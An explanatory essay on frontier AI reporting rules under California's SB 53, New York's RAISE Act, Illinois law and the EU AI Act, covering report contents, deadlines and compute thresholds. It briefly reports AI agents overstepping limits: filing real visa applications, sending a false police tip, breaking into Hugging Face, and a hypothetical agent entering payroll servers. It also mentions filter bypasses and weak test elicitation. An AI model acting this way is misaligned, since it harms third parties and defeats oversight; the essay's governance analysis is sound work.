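# Responsible reporting for frontier AI: what must be reported, how soon, and how the information is kept reliable

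## Why AI safety depends on what developers report

In AI governance, responsible reporting means that the companies building the most capable AI models tell governments, other developers and sometimes the public what they know about the dangers of those models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for this that companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require by law. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some of this reporting, and the European Union's AI Act has its own reporting requirements.

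The case for reporting starts from AI developers knowing more about their systems than regulators do. Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials cannot judge the risks of AI for themselves without comparable access.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they use computing power as a stand-in for capability. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting both the original training run and later modifications. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such a model. A coverage threshold is a test, like this one, that determines which developers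 or models a reporting duty applies to.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how an input becomes an output. Further rounds of training follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the behaviour it wants. The developer knows what was in the data, how much computing power the run used and exactly what it rewarded. Outsiders know none of this unless somebody tells them, and they may not even know that a training run is under way.

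The developer then tests the model. Staff measure what it can do, and "red teams" attack it to see whether its safeguards hold. The developer learns which attacks got through and knows which tests it never ran, while the public usually gets a system card, a document the developer writes and publishes with the model. Mistakes in testing can also affect the outside world. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

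Developers use many models internally before anyone else can, and some are never released. Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage, because there are no customers to notice problems. Internal use also falls outside the usual legal meaning of deployment. SB 53, for example, counts a model as deployed only once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use, the developer write a separate report explaining why it believes this is safe.

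Outsiders can begin to observe a model once it is released. Customers use it, researchers test it, and victims of misuse notice harm, but each sees only a small part of how it is used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see usage across all its customers. A developer that publishes the weights loses much of this information, since anyone can then run a copy. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. Working out which model or agent was responsible, and who was running it, is called attribution, and the developer's logs are often the best evidence.

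For most of a model's life, the developer is the only party with a full set of records, though outsiders do learn some things by themselves. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public heard of that year's incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and companies that agents had broken into. Developers also miss things. Anthropic took until late September to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July, and no reporting rule can make a developer report what it has not noticed.

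That dependence makes some officials uneasy. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in October 2026 that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### What the reports are for

Kolt and colleagues give reporting three goals. The first is to make the people who may have to act on a risk aware of it. For example, if a developer reports that its new model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals run, a national cybersecurity agency can tell hospitals to update their systems this week instead of next quarter.

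The second goal is better practice across the industry. If a developer reads that a rival's model helped with a dangerous step in biology, it can test its own model for the same ability or screen its customers more closely. Kolt and colleagues also expect outside scrutiny to push less careful companies to spend more on safety.

The third goal is to give regulators visibility into frontier AI, since they cannot write sensible rules without it. In the paper's example, national security experts who receive a report of new cyber or biological capabilities could propose further tests of the model or new governance measures.

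All three goals depend on decisions, so we can provisionally define safety-critical information as information that could change a decision about preventing or limiting severe harm from an AI model.

The 2024 paper relies largely on analogies with aviation, healthcare and finance to argue that reporting achieves these goals, and it offers no measurements from AI. The second goal seems the least certain of the three because it depends on how companies respond to being watched. Kolt and colleagues concede that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously. The case for regulatory visibility is stronger. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Reports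 let governments gather evidence in the meantime, even if reporting doesn't change how companies behave.

Incident reports can also be used to check whether safeguards work and to estimate risks for insurance policies, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Scheduled and event-triggered, confidential and public

Scheduled reports are due at a known point, such as the release of a model or the end of a quarter, and describe what the developer believes about its model when nothing in particular has happened. Event-triggered reports are due when an event meets a test called the event threshold. The time allowed for reporting is called the reporting clock, and it usually starts when the developer discovers the event.

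The event is normally an incident, in which an AI model caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls both "incidents" and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

Reports also differ in who may read them. SB 53 contains both scheduled and event-triggered duties, some public and some confidential:

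| What the developer files | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Before release or at the same time | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
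| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office; exempt from public-records requests |

Confidential reports can include more detail than public ones. A company can tell an agency exactly how an agent got out of a test network, while a public account with the same detail might help the next attacker. Confidentiality also eases a worry Hoefer describes, that a candid report of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. One response to this worry is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a party from some liability if it reports in good faith. But independent researchers cannot check confidential reports. California reduces this problem a little by requiring its emergency office to send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027.

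Formal reports also differ from the information companies share informally with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contrasts such sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, with incident reporting, which runs one way, from company to authority, after a defined event. The Forum warns against letting this sharing trigger incident reports, because companies that fear a legal filing every time they share information will stop sharing it.

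### The main regimes

Three American states have frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are the main elements of all three. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". With one exception, these involve actual harm. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also sets a 24-hour deadline for some incidents and requires quarterly filings on internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

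The EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". Differences between reporting regimes already matter in practice. GovAI reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified EU authorities, while Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The United States has no binding federal law of this kind. Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists notifying the government and informing the public as separate steps. On October 4, 2026, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). It is designing a reporting process, which its head said on October 17 should be timely and comprehensive; mandatory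 reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Several competing bills are before Congress. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the draft is an early, private text.

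### Speed, accuracy and breadth

A useful report arrives in time, is reliable, and is triggered by the right kind of event. California's legislature named the first two conditions in its findings for SB 53, which call for "timely and accurate information". The third is easier to overlook because, when it isn't met, there is often no report at all.

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent on a network rented from a supplier, and the network has a badly configured gateway. The agent gets through the gateway, finds a password that someone left in a public code repository, and logs into a payroll company's servers. It reads a few files and stops, and nobody is hurt. A second developer rents the same kind of network and will start its own tests next week.

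Suppose the first developer reports this accurately but takes two months to do so. By then the second developer's agent has gone through the same gateway, and the payroll company has deleted the access records that would have shown what the first agent read.

Now suppose the report arrives the next morning but is wrong, because an engineer only glanced at the logs and blamed a stolen laptop. The agency issues a warning about laptops, and the gateway stays open.

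If the law requires a report only when someone dies or is injured, the developer can investigate promptly and thoroughly and still lawfully tell no one. A reporting requirement can also be too broad. If developers must report every action that an agent attempts outside its instructions, the report about the gateway will be accurate and on time, but it will be one of four thousand filed that month, and no official will read it until the spring.

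Fixing one of these faults tends to make another worse. Finding the true cause may mean reading the logs of hundreds of agents, which nobody can do overnight. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will either produce premature, unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on the people who write them. Broader reporting also takes more time, because the company has to investigate each extra event and the agency has to read about it.

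The Forum therefore wants narrow, precise triggers for mandatory reporting, with near misses and minor incidents reported mostly through voluntary channels. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have a stake in how broad the duty is, but their point about overloaded readers is still valid. GovAI recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory. Hoefer's reason for including near misses is that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows only what failed once. In the invented case, voluntary reporting would make the second developer's safety depend on whether the first chose to report.

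Developers can avoid part of the conflict between speed and accuracy by quickly filing an initial report of what they know and a fuller account later. SB 53 allows this by letting them amend their first filing. However, the second filing adds to the reading of an official who already has four thousand filings. Severity scores would let the official start with the worst events, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to define these scores in advance for both incidents and near misses. But the developer assigns the score, often before it knows the cause, and a wrong first guess can lead the official to read about a serious event last.

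## Which information is safety-critical

The provisional definition of safety-critical information leaves out timing. A fuller test is whether the information might lead a recipient to act differently, in time to matter. Kolt and colleagues base their framework on much the same idea. They say developers should report "decision-relevant information", chosen to help governments, other developers and outside experts decide how to respond to new capabilities and risks.

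Some cases are easy to judge. A warning that a new model can find flaws in hospital software is much less useful a year later, when the hospitals have patched their software and five rival models have the same ability. A list of the languages a model supports would change almost no one's decisions, whenever it was reported.

Other cases are harder because a fact's importance depends on who receives it. News of a planned training run is useful to an agency that has power over such runs and staff who can follow a technical report, but of little use to an agency with neither. The developer also has to guess what the recipient already knows. For example, a few users asking odd questions about one disease may look trivial to the company but fit something a health agency has been following for weeks.

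Good news counts too. A careful test that finds no dangerous ability lets an agency put its few specialists to work on another model.

The word "might" makes the test too vague to work well as a legal duty. Read broadly, it covers nearly everything a developer knows, and officials would receive more reports than they could review. A nervous company would report everything, while a company that stayed silent could defend almost any omission. The test works much better as a guide for writing lists of reportable information and for judging the lists that lawmakers and companies have already written.

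### What developers could report

Kolt and colleagues list three categories of information. "Development and deployment" covers the model's architecture, data, computing power and training objectives, as well as the fields in which customers use it and trends in that use. It includes both current and upcoming training runs. "Risks and harms" covers test results from inside and outside the company, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous abilities such as deception, hacking or help with weapons. "Mitigations" covers the model's safeguards and the company's own precautions, such as staff vetting, customer screening and audits. Developers would also report any of these precautions that failed or that they never adopted.

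The paper's appendices apply the list to cybersecurity and biology. If a model turns out to be good at finding software flaws, its developer would report, under development and deployment, which cloud providers and data centres it used for training, which known flaws exist in its training software, and whether it intends the model for attack or defence. An agency that knows where the model is stored and how well it is protected can help defend it against theft. Under risks and harms, the developer would report the model's results in hacking tests and any case of someone using it to enter a network illegally. Other developers could then run the same tests on their own models. Under mitigations, the developer would report on encryption, software updates and controls on who can access the model.

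For a model with extensive biological knowledge, the developer would report the biological data it used for training and its intended users, such as the general public or one research community. It would also report its safety tests, including how much the model adds to what people can already do without AI. That comparison matters a great deal for the decision test, because an official has little reason to act on a high score if people could find the answers in any library. California's law similarly excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. As mitigations, the developer would report which papers it kept out of the training data, how it checks the identity of customers who want restricted abilities, and what it does when someone breaks the rules.

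### Why the categories overlap

The boundaries between categories matter because they determine who sees the information. Governments would see all of it, while other developers and outside experts would see everything except development and deployment information. But many facts fit two categories. Kolt and colleagues give the example of alignment techniques, the methods a developer uses to make a model behave as intended. These make a model safer, which is a reason to share them with rivals, but they also contribute to its capabilities, which is a reason not to.

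The appendices have the same problem. The government-only list for biology includes an evaluation of the model's general scientific abilities, including practical laboratory know-how. The list that rivals would see includes the results of tests for dangerous biological abilities. Some laboratory tests measure both. Training data is also hard to divide between the lists, because the papers a developer used count as development while the papers it left out count as a mitigation. Anyone who knows the field could infer a lot about one list from the other.

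Kolt and colleagues therefore decline to define the line precisely and offer the appendices as illustrations. That is reasonable in a proposal, since the same fact can matter to both commerce and safety, and the balance changes from case to case. A statute would need a firmer definition, because a company left to classify doubtful items itself will tend to call them development to keep them from competitors.

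### Reports that fall due on a schedule

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the classification problem by naming particular documents, such as California's transparency report on a new model. For smaller frontier developers, this report only has to include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Hardly any of this information would change a decision about severe harm.

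Developers above a revenue threshold must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their published safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. It sets no standard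 for the assessments, so a developer that did only a minimal assessment could comply by disclosing that.

A developer can also wait until release day to publish, so an official may read about a dangerous ability only on the day everyone else gains access to it.

California's quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use do better on this point because they can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents by replacing that requirement with confidential summaries sent to the state's emergency office. Developers must summarize "any assessment", so the office learns only about what the developer chose to examine. Three months is also a long time to wait for the next summary,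 since a company can start using a new model internally the day after it files.

The European Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and regulators presume that companies following it comply with the law. Under the Code, a developer writes a Model Report for each of its most advanced models. According to CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, the report must justify in detail the developer's judgement that the model's risks are acceptable and document how the developer identified, analysed and reduced them. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They choose their own acceptable levels of risk but must set them in measurable terms beforehand, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch.

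A regulator who reads such a justification can look for its weakest step, but the public usually can't, because developers publish summaries only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. Even then, they publish only what is needed to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what compliance might look like. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it as a template for an imaginary developer. The developer would finish its Model Report before putting the model on the market and repeat the full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. It could skip an assessment if, for example, the model had not changed since the last report or a more capable one was less than a month away. The template has a separate section on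 internal-use risk reports because it is meant to satisfy California's law as well as the Code.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. This covered training itself, months before a release report would be due. California's release reports and quarterly summaries include no notice of a planned training run. Kolt and colleagues point out that the executive order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Federal policy has since moved towards deregulation, while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

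### Why warnings matter before anything goes wrong

A dangerous ability exists before anyone misuses it, and that interval is the most valuable time defenders have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. A software company that learns this early can fix its product before an attack, whereas an incident report comes only after someone has used the flaw.

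Governments do act on a model's capabilities alone, before any incident. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, hazards and background. *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), the monitor's page on the Anthropic order, classifies the coverage as background because no harm or incident had occurred. Under a system that required reports only after incidents, the government would have received no report to act on. It is unclear whether the suspension prevented any harm.

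Failed safeguards should be reported early for the same reason. Suppose a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter on dangerous biology questions, and nobody has misused it yet. Two rival companies use similar filters, and each could check its own within a day if it knew. The failure is also easier to fix while only one tester knows about it.

Forecasts can give even more warning. METR's template has the developer estimate when its models may reach higher levels of risk, which would let an agency hire biologists or prepare a patching campaign before the model exists. Forecasts will often be wrong, and an agency that treats them as findings will waste money, but a rough date is more useful for planning than a precise test result on launch day.

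### What companies publish and promise

Beyond what the law requires, companies decide what to disclose. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier AI in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These documents describe how a company tests for severe risks and what it does about them. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report their models' scores on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

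The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, has the most detailed reporting schedule among the company documents discussed here. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report sets out how its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and an overall judgement of whether the benefits justify the risks. The company must also disclose where its practice departed from what the previous report described.

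These reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from serious misbehaviour by the model or from automating research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that it is using such a model internally. It may redact the public version but must disclose that each redaction exists. These requirements go further than California's summaries, but the policy is voluntary and the company can rewrite it, as it did comprehensively in February 2026.

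Promises to notify governments are thinner. The Future of Life Institute collected them up to early June 2026:

| Developer | What it has promised to tell governments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Incidents that the law requires it to report, within the legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | Nothing in writing; its survey answer was that no written rule requires it to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | It "aims" to share relevant information if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
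| Meta | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI and Mistral | The institute found no promise |

Anthropic previously pledged to notify a US government body whenever a model needed stronger protection than the company's "ASL-2" set of safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from late 2025. The governance commitments in Anthropic's July 2026 policy contain no such pledge. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic now says it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, recommend ways to detect and respond to them, and share this work with policymakers. This work could be very useful to a health agency, but sharing it is not the same as telling the government that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

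Google DeepMind's promise is the only one in the table that covers a dangerous capability itself, but it applies only if the company itself concludes that the model has reached the critical level and that the risk is unmitigated. If the company believes its safeguards work, the promise doesn't require it to tell anyone. An official might well want to know about the capability anyway, because safeguards can fail and the next company to reach the same capability may not have good ones.

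Meta's entry is new. The institute found no notification promise from the company in late 2025, and the present wording closely follows California's law, so it probably adds little to what Meta already has to do. OpenAI's blank entry means that an official can't count on hearing from it about a capability that no law covers, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

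National rules require the Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, to report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users. The institute notes that these rules are not directly tied to catastrophic risk. But Z.ai claimed in the 2025 survey that it has a 24-hour protocol and named contacts with government agencies for particular dangers such as biology and hacking.

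Companies also publish reports on misuse they have caught. OpenAI published nine between February 2024 and February 2026, covering banned accounts, influence campaigns and hacking groups. These reports are good evidence of how people misuse models, but they describe misuse that has already happened. The information-sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members covers worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which firms had taken part or what kinds of incident they had covered.

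Another problem with promises that depend on a capability threshold is that somebody has to decide when a model has crossed it. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is the better design, because under a threshold promise a company that decides a close call in its own favour reports nothing, and close calls are the cases outsiders would most like to see.

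### Would companies test less?

The most awkward objection, which Kolt and colleagues concede, is that companies may test less if they have to disclose what they find. A bad result can damage a company's reputation and help someone sue it. Since the Fable 5 suspension, a company might also fear losing a product if tests show that the product has a dangerous ability.

Skipping tests altogether would look bad, so a company is more likely to respond by testing less thoroughly. How much a test finds depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. They might let it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or have it reason step by step. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate.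 But a company that wanted a low score could get one by leaving these techniques out, and readers could not tell from a summary of the results.

Deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit and said the delay had improved the quality of the evaluations. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Outsiders can reasonably see the longer interval as good science, a relaxed commitment, or some of each.

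The best answer to the objection is to make testing compulsory too. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of every risk the developer identifies. A developer in the EU that avoids testing therefore breaks a rule even if it has nothing to disclose. California's rules are more open to the objection. They require large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but each company writes its own and can commit to little testing.

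Reports can also cover how the developer ran its tests. In their biology appendix, Kolt and colleagues ask for the size of the testing team, its members' skills, and how they fine-tuned the model or equipped it with tools. An expert who reads that two generalists spent a weekend on a biology evaluation will know that a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, which would address companies' fear of lawsuits but not of reputational damage or a government order to withdraw a product. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it. Such penalties deter false reports, but they don't apply to a company that truthfully reports that it ran no test, so they work properly only alongside a duty to test.

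Disclosure might even improve testing, if the outside scrutiny that Kolt and colleagues count on makes companies reluctant to skimp on tests. Companies might still avoid tests whose results they would have to disclose, so a law requiring disclosure should also require the tests. That risk is a poor reason to let companies withhold the results, because a government that never sees them can't tell a company that tests carefully from one that doesn't test at all.

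## Which developers and models are covered

A law that requires testing and reporting must specify which companies it covers. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so coverage thresholds are based mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

A developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of training data in advance. For most language models, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 35 trillion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in California's SB 53.

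The hardware provides a second estimate of training compute. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass 10²⁶ operations after about 58 days. An outsider who knows the size of the data centre and the length of the run can make the same estimate, so a company well past the threshold would struggle to deny it.

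Whether a model is covered is more open to argument when its training compute is close to the threshold. The state laws don't mention abandoned training runs or the operations a company uses to generate artificial training data with another model.

### The tests in four laws

The 10²⁶ threshold matches the reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California added a revenue threshold, shown in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A frontier developer above it is a "large frontier developer" and must report more. New York adopted both thresholds in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. Illinois did the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence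 Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

The EU reserves its heaviest duties, including reporting serious incidents, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". It is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| Law | Compute test | Further test for heavier duties | Route to coverage below the compute line |
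|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | None | Designation by the European Commission |

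New York's law applies only to models with some connection to the state and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that its definition could cover smaller companies that adapt someone else's large model, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. California and New York seem to rule this out because a frontier developer there must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. A start-up that adapts a free model with little compute wouldn't qualify. The Illinois definition omits that wording and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the specification, which probably means the same thing but is less clear.

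### Two companies with equally capable models

Suppose company A has $50 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Company B has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains more efficiently, so it gets a model with the same abilities from 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Company A is a frontier developer but not a large one. In California it must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers who handle such risks. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report or send the state summaries about internal use. New York and Illinois divide these reporting duties the same way, and Illinois also exempts company A from the annual audit. If a bigger company controls A and their combined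 revenue exceeds $500 million, A loses all these exemptions.

However, company A's duty to report incidents is hard to enforce. All three statutes provide civil penalties for failing to report an incident, but only for large frontier developers. Officials also may not know that A exists. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and will publish a list of them, but a smaller frontier developer can remain unknown to the state until it releases a model.

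Company B has no obligations under any of the three state laws, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to voluntarily report incidents involving models below the threshold, but B isn't a frontier developer.

Both companies' models exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the companies offer them in the EU, the law presumes that the models pose systemic risk, and both companies have the full set of duties unless they rebut that presumption. Company A's low revenue does not affect this classification.

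### How well compute tracks capability

Company B is invented, but a real company's more capable model can take less compute to train than its earlier one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. This is an outside estimate, and it doesn't show that GPT-5 fell below 10²⁶.

This matters even for companies that the law already covers. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern its frontier models. If its next model is more capable but falls below the threshold, California doesn't require the developer to publish a transparency report on that model or report incidents involving it.

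The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below California's training-compute threshold. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests measured weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, so they don't prove that DeepSeek's models posed a catastrophic risk. But they do suggest that a model's training compute is a poor guide to how well its developer has protected it.

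Compute thresholds can miss capable models in other ways. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, among the techniques that undermine them. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability from a training run well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer during use, and that computation does not count as training.

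A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁵ in two years. The state laws wouldn't cover it then, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the leading companies are also building larger data centres and training larger models. This is a reason to raise the threshold, because 10²⁶ operations becomes an ordinary size and the laws start to cover models far behind the best.

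Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A model that can help someone kill fifty people doesn't become safer because better models exist, so a law aimed at a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. A law aimed at unfamiliar abilities can reasonably raise its threshold, because officials know least about the most advanced models. The state laws use a single number for both purposes, since they define coverage by reference to the frontier and catastrophe by a fixed amount of harm.

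### Alternatives to a compute line

Lawmakers could instead define coverage by what a model can do. This would treat companies A and B alike, but neither would know before training whether the law applied to it. Regulators would also have to agree on tests and replace them as models reached the top scores. Companies would have a stronger reason to test their models poorly than under a disclosure rule, because a low score would exempt them from the law.

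Another option is to let an authority name the models it considers risky. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets a provider argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, even though it exceeds the compute threshold.

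Designation could cover a highly capable model trained with very little compute. But it means a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay outside the rules. The authority also needs enough staff and information to notice the model. LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025, before these duties took effect.

Company size is the most certain test, since accounts already record revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to a company's models. A size test would treat a supermarket chain as large and a start-up with billions from investors but no sales as small, so it works only alongside another test. The states' version also lags, so a frontier developer whose revenue grows from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

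The EU's combination seems the best of these. Most developers can tell from a simple calculation whether they are probably covered, and the Commission can still cover an unusual case. The states have the calculation but no way to cover company B.

### Who can change the numbers

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. Ziosi lists the choice of companies among the design decisions California makes as it begins to implement the law.

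The department must consider whether the definitions still identify models and developers at the frontier and, for the heavier duties, developers with ample resources. It must take account of federal and international thresholds and of advice from academics, industry and others. The statute also favours simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

Those last preferences all point towards compute and revenue rather than capability tests, so the department is more likely to propose new numbers than a new kind of test. "Well-resourced" does leave it some room to suggest counting investment or spending on compute as well as revenue. The legislature would have to pass any change to the law.

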